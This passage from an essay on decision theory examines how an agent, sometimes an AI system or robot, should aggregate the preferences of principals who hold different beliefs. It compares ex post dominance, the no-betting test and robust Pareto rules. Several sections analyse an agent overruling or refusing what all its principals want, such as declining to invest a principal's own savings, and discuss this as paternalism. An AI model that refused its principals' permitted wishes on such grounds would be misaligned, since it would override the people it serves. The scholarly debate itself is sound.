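An agent with its own probabilities can go further and disregard its principals' agreements about uncertain acts altogether. It then follows the ex post Pareto principle, which binds it only when they agree about outcomes, and it uses its own probabilities to weigh the possible outcomes of an act.

Welfare economists held this view well before Mongin proved his theorem. Ross Starr in 1973 and Peter Hammond in 1981 studied economies in which people with different beliefs trade goods under uncertainty. They found that judging a plan by people's expectations beforehand conflicts with judging it by its results, unless everyone's probabilities are the same. Mongin and Pivato (2016), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, recall that these economists saw only two solutions, to keep one standard and reject the other, and generally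 preferred to judge by results.

One reason is that facts differ from tastes. Alice is the authority on how much she likes cake, and a robot working for her can only take her word for it. But evidence can show that her opinion about the cake's colour is wrong. As Mongin and Pivato put the objection in their earlier survey, the ex ante Pareto principle extends people's sovereignty from values to factual judgments.

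Hammond also argued from consistency over time. According to Fleurbaey's *Assessing risky social decisions* (2006), Hammond combined dynamic consistency, under which the agent sticks to its plan, with a requirement that choices depend only on what can still happen. The cake-dividing robot of the first view meets the first condition but not the second. In a related dispute about fair lotteries, Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal replied in 1992 that choices may reasonably depend on the past. Anyone who thinks people should honour lost bets will agree, so Hammond's argument is unlikely to persuade a supporter of the first view.

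The third view is less restrictive than separate averaging. The agent must value an outcome more when its principals' utilities for it are higher, but this value need not be a weighted sum of those utilities, and the agent's probabilities need not come from its principals at all.

### Better whatever happens

The view's main appeal is that it respects dominance, so an act with a better outcome in every state always wins. The colour-dependent policy for the cake fails this test:

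| | Total utility if red | Total utility if green |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cake to Alice if red, to Bob if green | 30 | 30 |
| Share the cake | 40 | 40 |

A robot that weights its owners equally can see that sharing is better without looking at the cake.

Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, imagines an adviser who knows everything about the world and values outcomes exactly as the agent does. The agent should take this adviser's advice. When one act is better in every state, the agent can work out the advice for itself, because the adviser would recommend that act whichever state is the true one. Fleurbaey limits the argument to these cases because, if two acts are equally good in some states, one of those may be the true state, and the adviser might then have no preference.

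He also describes a climate change with two possible courses. In one, the far north and south gain while the tropics suffer, and in the other the reverse happens. Either way, the distribution of well-being is much worse than before. But if everyone has a good enough chance of gaining, nobody's expected utility falls, and an agent that looks only at expected utilities will consider the change harmless. Such cases are easier to find when beliefs differ, since each region may be confident that the other will suffer.

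Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, use the same idea against the ex ante Pareto principle. A stranger, Teresa, can save two children, Adam and Bill, from going blind. One medicine leaves both with moderately poor sight (a utility of 0.8). A second gives one child perfect sight (1) and the other very poor sight (0.65), with each child equally likely to get the better result. The second medicine gives each child an expected utility of 0.825, so a guardian of either child would choose it.

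But if the guardians knew which child would be lucky, they would disagree. Teresa cares especially about the worse off, so she would choose the first medicine whichever child was lucky. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose it now.

This case depends on Teresa's concern for equality, because the second medicine has the higher total, 1.65 against 1.6. The cake example doesn't depend on that concern. Even when an agent simply adds up utilities, people with different beliefs can all prefer an act that has a lower total in every state.

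Contradictory beliefs don't always have this effect. In Mongin and Pivato's example, one person gives a state a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.4. An act is worth 20 to the first and −10 to the second in that state, and these values are swapped if the state doesn't occur. Each expects 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8, so both prefer the act to one worth nothing. Their agreement is spurious, since each expects to gain at the other's expense. But their total payoff is 10 whether or not the state occurs, so the act is also better by dominance.

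### Unanimity against dominance

Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, show how general the conflict is. They begin with a rule that both sides can accept, which binds the agent only when all its principals prefer an act and the act's outcome is also better in every state. With some further conditions, the agent must then score each act by

γ × (weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities) + (1 − γ) × (the agent's own expected utility),

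where γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 this is the agent of the first view, and at γ = 0 it is the agent of the third. Apart from technicalities, Ceron and Vergopoulos prove that an agent can respect every agreement only at γ = 1, and dominance in every case only at γ = 0, unless everyone has the same probabilities.

They do not think dominance should always be decisive. They contrast the duel with the case of a father who can pay for three years of university for each of his two children, or for eight years for whichever does better in the next school test. Each child is pessimistic and puts the chance of doing better at only one-third. Each therefore expects 2.67 years from the test and prefers the guaranteed three. But whoever does better, the test produces eight years of education in total, while the equal division produces six. Dominance therefore favours the test, but it seems wrong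 to impose it when both children prefer the equal division.

An agent with a suitable γ can forbid the duel and still give each child three years. If it averages the two people's utilities in both parts of the formula, γ must lie between 0.75 and about 0.95. This agent would also divide the cake by colour, which requires only that γ exceed 0.42. But the only apparent justification for this range is that it fits our intuitions about three examples. Fleurbaey objects that earlier mixtures of ex ante and ex post standards combine the drawbacks of both.

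A supporter of the first view can also deny that the robot violates dominance. By the robot's own valuation, which varies with the state, giving Alice a red cake is better than sharing it. Fleurbaey rules out such valuations, arguing that if the utilities record everything relevant about a situation, we must judge the same utilities the same way in every state. Neither Alice nor Bob cares about the colour, so it can't justify a different verdict. But perhaps it matters that Bob accepted the risk of getting nothing, and the utilities leave that out.

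*Welfare and autonomy under risk* (Cibinel 2024) examines what this thought implies when people agree on all the probabilities. One policy gives 10 units of welfare to one of two people, with even odds, and none to the other. A second policy gives each person 5. Two people who like risk may both prefer the first policy, while two who dislike it may both prefer the second. If the agent respects each pair's shared preference as well as dominance, it must rank an outcome of 10 and 0 above one of 5 and 5 for the first pair and below it for the second. The welfare levels are the same for both pairs, so something besides welfare must affect how good an outcome is.

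Cibinel then proves that every theory of this kind either fails to respect the value of welfare in at least one important way or favours some people over others in choices without any risk because of their attitudes to risk. The robot has a similar problem, because after it sees a red cake, it keeps favouring Alice in later choices that have nothing to do with colour.

### Whose probability, and whose decision

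The robot's probability for red makes no difference in the cake example, but in most choices the probability matters. The agent with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 backs the project only if it puts the probability of success above about 0.55, which lies between its principals' estimates of 0.6 and 0.3. The third view requires the agent to use its own probability but does not specify how to arrive at it.

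Fleurbaey sets this question aside. The evaluator in his model may have learned from other people's opinions, but the model begins with the evaluator's "fully updated probability vector". An AI system could act as the evaluator and use its own forecasts instead of an average of its principals' beliefs. Its principals would then depend on how accurate those forecasts are, and the system might refuse something they all wanted because it disagreed with them about the probabilities.

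Fleurbaey's main theorem does give some weight to people's preferences about risk. It assumes dominance and two limited forms of the Pareto principle, one for certain outcomes and one for risks that leave everyone equally well off whatever happens. Each outcome has an equally distributed equivalent, which is the utility level that would be just as good if everyone had it. The theorem's assumptions imply that the agent must choose the act with the highest expected equivalent.

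Suppose an agent judges outcomes by the sum of the square roots of people's utilities. Giving one person a whole cake, worth 30 to them and 0 to the other person, has an equivalent of 7.5, while sharing the cake has an equivalent of 20. Now suppose two people face an even chance of both getting 100 or both getting 0, and could have 40 each for certain instead. Both prefer the gamble. If the agent took the expected sum of square roots, it would refuse the gamble, which scores 10 against about 12.6 for the certain option. If it took the expected equivalent instead, it would compare 50 with 40 and accept.

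However, the theorem uses the agent's probabilities to calculate everybody's expected utility. If the agent thought the good result had only a 30% chance, it would value the gamble at 30 and refuse it, even if both people were sure the chance was 50%. Nobody could end up worse off than anyone else, and neither act is better in every state, so dominance gives the agent no reason to overrule them. Dominance also gives it no reason to stop principal 1 from investing their own savings, since the venture gains if E happens and loses if it doesn't. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say that their argument has no force when only one person's interests are at stake or when everyone gains or loses together. In such cases, the third view needs the further claim that the agent's probabilities are better than its principals'.

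Critics call this paternalism. Ceron and Vergopoulos apply the word to any rule that ignores a person's beliefs unless everyone shares them. They see a tension in requiring the agent to meet Savage's standard of rationality while ignoring the beliefs of principals who also meet it. Cibinel is more sympathetic to overruling people whose beliefs are false or rest on much less evidence than the agent has, though he notes that a firm opponent of paternalism would still defer to them.

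Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve chose their example to avoid this dispute. They begin with a US task force's 2009 recommendation against routine mammograms for women in their forties. The task force judged that, for each woman, the expected harms slightly exceeded the expected benefits. But the officials, or the doctors who follow their advice, may count as agents of the women affected. Partly for this reason, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve turn to a stranger who treats children and has no instructions to follow and no adult's autonomy to respect. Their argument therefore supports overruling principals less strongly than it first appears to.

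### When an outcome is itself uncertain

The third view must also distinguish outcomes, where agreement binds the agent, from uncertain acts, where it doesn't. But "Bob gets the cake" becomes an uncertain prospect once we consider whether the cake contains nuts. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Broome used for his version of the impossibility theorem, outcomes and uncertain prospects are the same kind of thing. Hild, Jeffrey and Risse (2003), in *Flipping and ex post aggregation*, argue that an ex post agent's decision can therefore depend on how much detail it considers, and may keep reversing as it considers more.

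Hild (2001), in *The Instability of Robust Aggregation*, requires a finer description to preserve each person's probabilities for the original states and expected utilities for the original options. In his example, directors deciding whether to build a plant in Europe first ignore the exchange rate, then include it, and then add further details such as the stock market.

We can choose numbers that reverse the decision at every step. Suppose there are two directors, and not building is worth 0 to both. Director 1 gives the euro a 90% chance of rising and director 2 gives it 10%. Whatever the euro does, director 1 gives share prices a 90% chance of rising and director 2 gives them 10%.

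| Result of building | Director 1 | Director 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Plant, euro rises | 2 | −8 | −6 |
| Plant, euro does not rise | −8 | 2 | −6 |
| Plant, euro rises, shares rise | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Plant, euro rises, shares do not | 20 | −10 | 10 |
| Plant, euro does not rise, shares rise | −10 | 20 | 10 |
| Plant, neither rises | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The three descriptions are consistent. For director 1, a plant is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = 1 when we include the euro, and a plant with a rising euro is worth 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 20 = 2 when we also include share prices. The other figures match too. But an agent that adds up the directors' utilities builds the plant on the first description, refuses on the second and builds again on the third, whatever its own probabilities. Both directors want the plant on all three descriptions, so an agent that used each director's own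 expected utility would build it every time.

Hild proves in *Stable Aggregation of Preferences* that every Pareto-optimal ex post rule is open to such reversals. If the rule's ranking of two options also ignores all other options, the reversals can continue indefinitely. Ex ante rules that ignore other options in this way are stable.

The best reply is that the first description did not describe a real outcome. Each director's utility of 1 for the plant already included a disputed forecast about the euro, so the directors were still agreeing about an uncertain act. Fleurbaey assumes that a description of an outcome includes everything relevant to its value, and on that assumption only the last description could count as describing an outcome. The agent should therefore keep adding detail until the remaining disputes no longer matter.

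No agent will ever describe an outcome completely, but it may not have to. When the agent adds a detail with two possibilities, its estimate of the plant's value to a director changes by the gap between the agent's probability and the director's, times the difference the detail makes to that director. If the agent gives the euro a 50% chance of rising, the change is 0.4 × 10 = 4 for each director, which lowers the estimate from 1 to −3. If the gap were 0.02, the change would be 0.2 and the decision would stand. The agent can reasonably stop adding details when no further dispute that it knows of could change the decision. This makes the line between outcomes and acts less arbitrary, although an agent may still overlook a dispute that would have changed the decision.

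### Two kinds of uncertainty

Mongin and Pivato start from the third view but keep part of the ex ante Pareto principle. They divide each state of the world into two parts. People may disagree about the probabilities of the subjective part, such as the colour of a cake, but not about those of the objective part, such as the toss of a coin. The agent must follow the principals' shared preference when nothing is uncertain or when only the objective part is unknown.

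Suppose the robot could also toss a fair coin for the whole cake. For any given colour, Alice and Bob each value the toss at 15 and sharing at 20, so the robot must prefer sharing to the toss. If it doesn't mind which of them gets a whole cake, it must consider the colour-dependent policy as good as the toss, because both give the whole cake to one person, so it must prefer sharing to that policy too. Alice and Bob both prefer the colour-dependent policy to sharing, but their agreement does not bind the robot because it depends on the colour.

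Since everyone accepts the coin's odds, Harsanyi's reasoning applies once the colour is fixed, and the agent's utility must be a weighted sum of its principals' utilities. This excludes agents with a concern for equality like Teresa's. If a whole cake were worth 50, Alice and Bob would both rather toss for it than share it, since the toss would be worth 25 to each of them and sharing only 20. An agent that added up the square roots of their utilities would still share the cake, because giving it all to one person scores about 7.1 and sharing it scores about 8.9.

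The agent's probabilities for the subjective part don't have to be an average of its principals' probabilities. Mongin and Pivato count this as an advantage over the theorem of Gilboa and colleagues, because people often have private information that an average would lose. They also develop a compromise that starts from the ex ante side, partly in response to Hild and colleagues, but reject it because it still requires the agent to respect spurious agreements.

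Their preferred solution requires someone to decide in advance which uncertainties are objective. That is easy for a coin toss but much harder for the success rate of a new drug, where people may agree on a number for different reasons. Pivato and Tchouante's later approach avoids some of this difficulty by relying on bets whose odds hardly depend on people's beliefs.

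## Fourth view: approve only what holds up under doubt about the beliefs

Two principals may both want a change while the agent doubts the beliefs behind their choice. If the agent does not have to rank every pair of options, it can approve the change only if their agreement would hold up under some doubt about those beliefs. It can withhold approval without claiming that the old option was better or that it knows who is right.

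Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, motivate this view with two mathematically equivalent trades. In the first, two people each own an apple and a banana. One values an apple as much as two bananas and the other values a banana as much as two apples, so they swap, and each ends up with two of their favourite fruit. In the second, Ann and Bill each own a dollar. Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is 1/3. They bet their dollars on it, and each expects to end up with 2/3 × $2 = $1.33.

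Trading a dollar payable only if oil is expensive for a dollar payable only if it is not is like trading the apple for the banana, because each person gives up the one they value less. The ordinary Pareto principle therefore approves both trades. Gilboa and colleagues find only the fruit swap compelling, because two people can like different fruit without either being mistaken, but the chance of expensive oil cannot be both 2/3 and 1/3. *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2013) makes the same point with a ring that sells for $100. The sale is unobjectionable if the buyer finds the ring beautiful, but questionable if the buyer thinks it can foretell the future and the seller knows of no such power.

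### The no-betting test

A principal is involved in a change if there is at least one state in which they are not indifferent between the old outcome and the new one. Replacing act *g* with act *f* passes the no-betting test if somebody is involved and two conditions hold:

- Every involved principal prefers *f* to *g*, each judging by their own beliefs.
- There is a single probability distribution under which every involved principal would prefer *f* to *g*, each keeping their own utilities.

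The distribution in the second condition doesn't have to match anyone's actual beliefs. The oil bet fails this condition because Ann gains only if the probability of expensive oil is above 1/2, and Bill only if it is below 1/2.

The test can approve a deal between people who disagree. Agnes has an idea for a company that would make $10 million if it succeeds and lose the initial $1 million if it fails. She puts the chance of success at 0.9 but does not want to risk her own money. Barry, who runs a venture capital fund, puts the chance at 0.3, but he will invest the million in return for half the profit. He would gain $5 million or lose $1 million, so he wants the deal if the probability of success, p, satisfies 5p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/6. Agnes has nothing to lose and wants the deal at any positive probability. Any belief above 1/6 therefore supports the deal for both of them, and since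 both of their beliefs are above 1/6, the deal does not depend on their disagreement.

The cake and the duel both fail the test. Alice prefers dividing the cake by colour to sharing it only if the probability of red is above 2/3, and Bob only if it is below 1/3.

Separate averaging rejected principal 1's venture with a tiny guaranteed benefit for principal 2, but this test approves it, because principal 1 gains at any probability of E above 2/3 and principal 2 gains at any probability.

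The test also approves the spurious agreement in Mongin and Pivato's example, where each person gains 20 in the state they consider more likely and loses 10 in the other. Their disagreement makes the act look better to them, but the test approves it because each would still expect to gain 5 at a shared probability of 0.5.

The second condition depends on the principals' utilities, not their actual beliefs. An agent that knows those utilities only has to check that everyone wants the change and then look for a suitable probability distribution. Gayer and colleagues show that linear programming can find one quickly.

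### Why the excluded changes amount to bets

Gilboa and colleagues prove that a change meets the second condition exactly when, for every way of weighting the involved principals, it raises the weighted sum of their utilities in at least one state. A change therefore fails if, for some fixed weights, it does not raise that sum in any state. Dividing the cake by colour fails at equal weights, which is also why the third view rejected it.

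The proof uses a game in which one player picks a state, the second picks a principal, and the first receives that principal's gain from the change in that state. A belief under which everybody gains is a way of randomising over states that gives the first player an expected profit whichever principal the second picks. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, such a belief exists exactly when the first player has a profitable reply to every way the second could randomise over principals. The second player's probabilities are the weights in the theorem being proved.

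Gilboa and colleagues connect the test with betting by considering people who care only about their own money and do not enjoy risk. A bet is a change that everyone involved wants, that starts from a position in which none of them bears any risk, and that adds no money to their total in any state. No bet can pass the test, because under any single belief the expected gains add up to zero or less, so at least one person expects no gain. That person starts with a guaranteed amount and does not enjoy risk, so they would not prefer the bet under that belief.

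People who already bear risk can still insure each other. Suppose two equally cautious people have $4 between them whatever happens. The first has $1 if oil is expensive and $3 if it is not, and the second has the reverse. If both want to replace the $1 and $3 with $1.50 and $2.50, the change passes because it reduces the risk each bears. A change to 50 cents and $3.50 fails even if both want it, because it increases that risk. The agent can tell the two changes apart without asking what either person believes.

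A second theorem shows that if people want one of the excluded changes, for which no common belief exists, an outsider can design a bet that at least two of them would accept from any riskless starting point. The outsider needs to know their utilities and that they want the change, but nothing else about their beliefs.

The cake example shows how to build such a bet. Compared with sharing, dividing by colour gives Alice 10 more if the cake is red and 20 less if it is green, and the reverse for Bob. These gains and losses can be multiplied by equal weights of 0.5 and turned into small payments, say in cents. Alice then receives 5 cents if the cake is red and pays 10 if it is green, and Bob does the opposite. Either way, 5 cents are left over, and splitting them equally between Alice and Bob makes an even bet of 7.5 cents on the colour. Anyone who wants to divide the cake by colour must be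 more than two thirds sure that it is the colour that favours them, so both will accept the bet. A bookmaker could keep part of the surplus as a certain profit.

A change that passes the test gives the bookmaker no such opportunity, since people with identical beliefs might also have wanted it. This seems a good reason to be suspicious of the excluded changes, but it does not prove that they are harmful. Gilboa and colleagues present the test as a minimal restriction on the Pareto principle.

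### Tests built on the principals' own beliefs

Gayer and colleagues describe two relatives who might question the oil bet. If Ann and Bill were siblings, their mother might apply the no-betting test and ask for one consistent story in which both gain. If they were strangers, Ann's father might ask her whether the trade is in good faith, since by her own beliefs she is taking advantage of Bill's mistake. His question leads to a stricter test, which requires every involved principal to prefer the change under their own beliefs and under the beliefs of each of the others.

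Agnes and Barry's deal passes, because both would want it whether the chance of success were 0.3 or 0.9. Ada and Babbage's deal fails, because Ada would not want it at 0.3. She will have to work 16 hours a day for three years to build her company, and Babbage will invest $1 million for half of a $9 million profit. Ada puts the chance of success at 0.9 and Babbage puts it at 0.3, the same two beliefs as Agnes and Barry. Suppose the work costs Ada the equivalent of $3 million. By her own belief she gains 0.9 × 4.5 − 3 = $1.05 million, but by Babbage's she loses $1.65 million. Babbage is happy to invest but would advise his own daughter against doing the same work on Ada's terms. The no-betting test approves the deal, since both gain at 0.9.

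The father's standard is demanding for an agent to enforce. Ada has heard Babbage's opinion, bears the cost of the work herself, and may be right about her company. Yet under this test, a partner's doubts are enough to stop the agent from approving, even though that partner wants to go ahead.

In *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) evaluate changes under every mixture, or weighted average, of the principals' beliefs. In one version, the agent fixes weights for its principals and considers a change better only if it raises the weighted sum of their expected utilities under every mixture. Checking each principal's own belief is enough, because a change that raises this sum under each belief also raises it under any mixture.

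In Brunnermeier and colleagues' example, Joe is 90% sure that a pillow has a natural filling, and Bob is 90% sure that the filling is artificial. They bet $100, but they have to cut the pillow open to find out who is right, and they will split the $50 cost of replacing it. Each expects to gain 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 − 25 = $55. Together they lose $50 whatever the filling is, so at equal weights the mixture test ranks the bet below not betting. The no-betting test doesn't approve the bet, but it doesn't rank it below not betting either, because it never ranks options against a preference that everyone shares.

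The table compares the three tests, with equal weights and with utility in the money examples equal to money, except that Agnes dislikes risk.

| Proposed change | No-betting test | Gayer and colleagues' test | Every mixture of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on oil instead of keeping a dollar each | Not approved | Not approved | Equally good |
| Barry funds Agnes | Approved | Approved | Better |
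| Babbage funds Ada | Approved | Not approved | Unranked |
| Divide the cake by colour instead of sharing | Not approved | Not approved | Worse |
| Invest principal 1's savings, with a tiny benefit to principal 2 | Approved | Not approved | Unranked |

The mixture test depends on the weights. If Alice's weight is 0.8, dividing the cake by colour scores 22.2 at a 90% chance of red and 7.8 at a 10% chance, while sharing always scores 20, so the agent cannot rank them.

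Brunnermeier and colleagues' other version avoids weights by classifying options one at a time. An option is inefficient if, for every mixture of beliefs, some alternative would be better for people who all held that mixture. It is efficient if no mixture has such an alternative. An option that has a better alternative under some mixtures but not others remains unclassified.

The alternative can vary with the mixture. If Alice and Bob both thought red had a 50% chance, both would prefer sharing the cake to the colour-dependent policy. If both thought red had a 90% chance, that policy would be worth 27 to her and 3 to him, and she would prefer it to sharing. But both would do better with an 80% chance of giving her the whole cake and a 20% chance of sharing it, which would be worth 28 to her and 4 to him. A similar alternative exists for every mixture, so the colour-dependent policy is inefficient,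 even though Alice and Bob, with their actual beliefs, both prefer it to sharing.

### Which hypothetical beliefs to allow

The no-betting test lets the agent consider any belief, even one that contradicts what all its principals think. Gilboa and colleagues defend this by arguing that when people disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so all of them may be.

Qu (2017), in *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance*, objects to the no-betting test with another pillow example. Alice and Bob bet on the filling. If it is goose down, each gains $30. If it is polyester, Alice gains $10 and Bob loses $100, and if it is feather, Bob gains $10 and Alice loses $100. Both give goose down a 10% chance, but Alice gives polyester 80% and feather 10%, while Bob gives them the reverse, so each expects to gain $1. Under any shared belief that gives goose down a 10% chance, their expected gains add up to 0.1 ×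 60 − 0.9 × 90 = −$75, so at least one of them must expect to lose. The no-betting test still approves the bet, because both would expect to gain if they shared the belief that goose down had a 70% chance, feather 20% and polyester 10%.

Qu therefore requires the imagined belief to keep every probability on which all the principals agree. He argues that the reason to interfere with a trade is that beliefs conflict, and they don't conflict about those events. The drawbacks are that the agent has to find out what its principals believe and that an error they all share goes unchallenged.

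Gilboa and colleagues admit a related weakness. If we add a state in which the change brings everybody eternal bliss, the change passes, even if all the principals consider that state impossible. Dividing the cake by colour would pass if the list of states included one in which it gave Alice and Bob a whole cake each. They conclude that one must define the states with care. That offers little protection when the agent draws up the list itself, since it could get almost any shared wish approved by including a far-fetched possibility. Qu's condition prevents this, as do the tests that use only the principals' own beliefs.

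### Principals who are unsure themselves

A principal who doubts their own beliefs may consider several probabilities plausible. *Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) represents each principal's beliefs as a set of probability distributions, and the agent may have a set too. A principal robustly prefers one act to another if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in their set. The robust Pareto principle requires the agent to share any robust preference that all its principals have.

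In their example, the European Commission evaluates a climate policy on behalf of France and Britain. The French government puts the chance of 4°C of warming under the policy at 10% to 50%, and the British government puts it at 40% to 60%. Suppose each government has a preference between some pair of outcomes that the other values equally. Danan and colleagues prove that the Commission's utility must then be a weighted sum of the two governments' utilities. If both weights are positive, the Commission may use only probabilities that both governments consider plausible, those from 40% to 50%.

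This is because, among acts that matter only to France, the Commission must prefer one to another whenever France robustly does. It therefore cannot take seriously a probability that France has ruled out. The same goes for Britain.

If the French range were 10% to 30%, no probability would be plausible to both, and the Commission would have to ignore one government. When every principal has a single probability, the ranges overlap only if those probabilities are identical. Letting the agent leave options unranked therefore does not by itself avoid Mongin's result. Danan and colleagues prove that if all the principals maximise expected utility, an agent that follows the robust principle must do so too.

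Their remedy is to apply the principle only to acts over which tastes agree. Two acts are common-taste acts if the principals' utilities over the acts' possible outcomes, and over all mixtures of those outcomes, are the same apart from the choice of zero and unit. If every principal robustly prefers one such act to another, the agent must too. This common-taste principle holds exactly when the agent's utility is a weighted sum of the principals' utilities and every probability distribution the agent uses is a weighted average of distributions the principals find plausible. The Commission may then use any probability from 10% to 60%, even if the French range is only 10% to 30%.

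Danan and colleagues also show that, in versions of the tests that allow ties, any change the common-taste principle supports passes Gayer and colleagues' test, and any change that passes that test also passes the no-betting test. An agent that respects all the common-taste agreements also respects everything that passes Gayer and colleagues' test. If such an agent considers every mixture of its principals' beliefs plausible, it follows Brunnermeier and colleagues' rule, which *Robust Social Planning* (2025) also describes as a special case of Danan and colleagues' framework.

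The remedy is harder to apply when plausibility comes in degrees. In Nakamura's model, restricting the Pareto principle to common-taste acts works only with an ad hoc assumption. He leaves open whether some other reasonable restriction would let the agent respect everyone.

Kurata and Nakamura show how fragile the robust principle is by adding a dual of the Pareto principle, their rule that the agent must respect its principals' shared hesitation. The robust principle prevents the agent from having doubts that a principal with positive weight lacks, and the added rule requires it to have every doubt that such a principal has, so its set of distributions must equal that of every principal with positive weight. If the principals' tastes differ and that set contains more than one distribution, as with the two politicians considering a reform, only one principal can have positive weight, and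 that person dictates the agent's beliefs and tastes.

The dual condition causes no such trouble when everybody knows the odds, as in Kurata and Nakamura's model of people who are unsure of their own tastes. It also causes none under uncertainty if it applies only to common-taste acts. The agent's set of distributions must then include any distribution that all its principals find plausible. This restricted condition is compatible with Danan and colleagues' common-taste principle, and if the principals all have the same set of distributions, the two conditions together require the agent to adopt that set.

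### Approving changes one at a time

An agent that approves a series of changes can end up with an outcome it would not have approved in a single step. Gayer and colleagues give an example in which principal 1 is certain that event E will happen and principal 2 is certain that it won't.

| | Principal 1 if E | Principal 1 if not E | Principal 2 if E | Principal 2 if not E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
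| After the first change | 2 | −1 | −3 | 2 |
| After the second change | 4 | −4 | −4 | 4 |

Both principals want each change. The first passes the no-betting test because both would gain at any probability of E between 1/3 and 2/5, and the second passes because both would gain at any probability between 3/5 and 2/3. But going straight from the start to the end fails the test, because one principal would gain only if the probability were above 1/2 and the other only if it were below 1/2.

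Gayer and colleagues show that this cannot lead to a bet if each change only redistributes a fixed amount of money in every state. Their own test always avoids the problem, because if everyone wants each of two changes under every principal's beliefs, everyone also wants the combined change under those beliefs. An agent that uses the no-betting test could compare each proposal with the starting point as well as the current position.

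Combining separate decisions causes a deeper problem. Suppose principal 2 also has some savings, and a venture that gains 1 if E does not happen and loses 2 if it does. Each principal's venture passes the test alone, since it involves only its owner. A proposal that combines them fails, because principal 1 needs the probability of E to be above 2/3 and principal 2 needs it to be below 1/3, even though neither venture affects the other.

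Crès and Tvede (2018), in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, turn this into a general objection. They propose three conditions for anyone who approves or bans trades:

- Approve any trade that everyone involved wants if all the parties have the same beliefs.
- If several unrelated trades of this kind are acceptable separately, approve them together.
- If two unrelated trades are acceptable together, approve either of them alone.

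They prove that the only policy that satisfies all three conditions is to approve every trade that the parties want. Adding two people to the oil bet shows why. Cai shares Ann's beliefs but will have $2 if oil is expensive and only 10 cents if it is not, so Cai agrees to give Ann a dollar if oil is expensive and to get a dollar from her if it is not. Djal shares Bill's beliefs, has the opposite problem, and makes the opposite trade with Bill. The first two conditions make both trades acceptable, separately and together.

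But each of the four people would end up with the same amount of money as before if Ann bet with Bill while Cai and Djal insured each other. By the third condition, the bet between Ann and Bill must therefore be acceptable on its own.

The no-betting test and Gayer and colleagues' test both violate the second condition. They reject the four-person package, although nobody in it trades with anyone who has different beliefs. A defender could say that no single set of beliefs implies that all four people gain, so we should doubt that the package is an improvement. Crès and Tvede reply that such cases are common. Some people follow religious rules and others don't, and no single probability that God exists justifies both choices, but few people would want a planner to intervene for that reason.

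The defender could instead insist on judging each trade separately. The verdict would then depend on who trades with whom, even when each person ends up with the same amount either way, and people would have a reason to look for partners whose trades with them pass the test. This seems the most serious difficulty with the approach for an agent that looks after its principals' affairs for years, because the agent needs a rule about what counts as one decision and none of the tests provides one.

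### Consenting adults

In *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, Duffie (2014) asks why anyone should stop two adults from betting if they know that they disagree and cannot both be right, still want to bet, and hurt nobody else. Duffie finds the Pareto principle more persuasive than any principle that rejects such a trade, and sees both beliefs and utilities as matters of personal taste.

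Duffie's argument relies on a problem Mongin raised about state-dependent utility: choices alone do not separate probabilities from utilities. Ann behaves like someone who gives expensive oil a probability of 1/2 but values a dollar twice as much when oil is expensive. If Bill also gives it 1/2 but values a dollar twice as much when oil is not expensive, the oil bet is just like the fruit swap and passes the no-betting test. Duffie asks why the agent should treat this description differently from the one in which Ann and Bill hold different beliefs, when both predict the same choices.

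Gayer and colleagues reply that utilities and beliefs play different roles. After the price of oil is known, Ann's utility still measures how well off she is, but her earlier probability no longer matters. People also argue about probabilities in a way they don't argue about taste in vegetables. Nobody can calculate the objective chance that North Korea will launch a nuclear attack within two years, but evidence would move most people's estimates in similar directions.

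This is a reasonable answer to the claim that beliefs are just tastes, but the agent still can't tell from it which description is true of Ann. Duffie shows that under standard assumptions, someone who disagrees about the average return of a risky asset trades exactly like someone who agrees about it but is hedging an existing risk. Gilboa and colleagues suggest that a regulator could specify in advance which utility functions people may use to justify a trade. That would stop Ann from passing off a bet as a need, but it would also block the trade for a haulier who really needs more money when oil is expensive.

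The case for a test is stronger when the people who bet will not bear the losses. Gilboa and colleagues are most concerned about institutions that manage other people's money, such as two retirement funds that trade only because their managers disagree. Duffie's question about consenting adults has much less force there, but it keeps its force when the agent's principals are adults risking their own money. The fourth view then needs some further reason to withhold approval from what they both want.

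### Choosing among unranked options

An agent often has to act even when its test doesn't rank the options. Gilboa and colleagues intend their test for trades that people can make or decline. They accept that a country deciding whether to build nuclear power plants or go to war has to choose for everyone, and for such decisions they point to separate averaging, which ranks all the options.

Danan and colleagues offer a way to choose without settling on one probability. The agent first discards any option that another available option beats under every distribution it considers plausible. It then gives each remaining option the score

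α × (lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility),

where α is a degree of caution between 0 and 1, which may differ from option to option. They prove that any transitive way of completing the agent's ranking takes this form if it keeps the rankings the agent already has and meets a mild continuity condition.

Principal 1 expects the project to succeed with probability 0.6, and principal 2 with probability 0.3. An agent with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 values the project at 5.36 under the first belief and 3.08 under the second, and the safe option at 5. If the agent considers everything between the two beliefs plausible, it cannot rank the options. With the same α for both, it backs the project only if α is below about 0.16. The principals' preferences do not determine α, so somebody has to choose it, as with the weights.

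A cautious agent can also overrule a principal about their own affairs. If the agent considers every probability of E from 0.1 to 0.9 plausible and uses an α of 1, it values principal 1's venture at (0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 2) = −1.7 times principal 1's weight. It therefore refuses to invest, as an averaging agent does.

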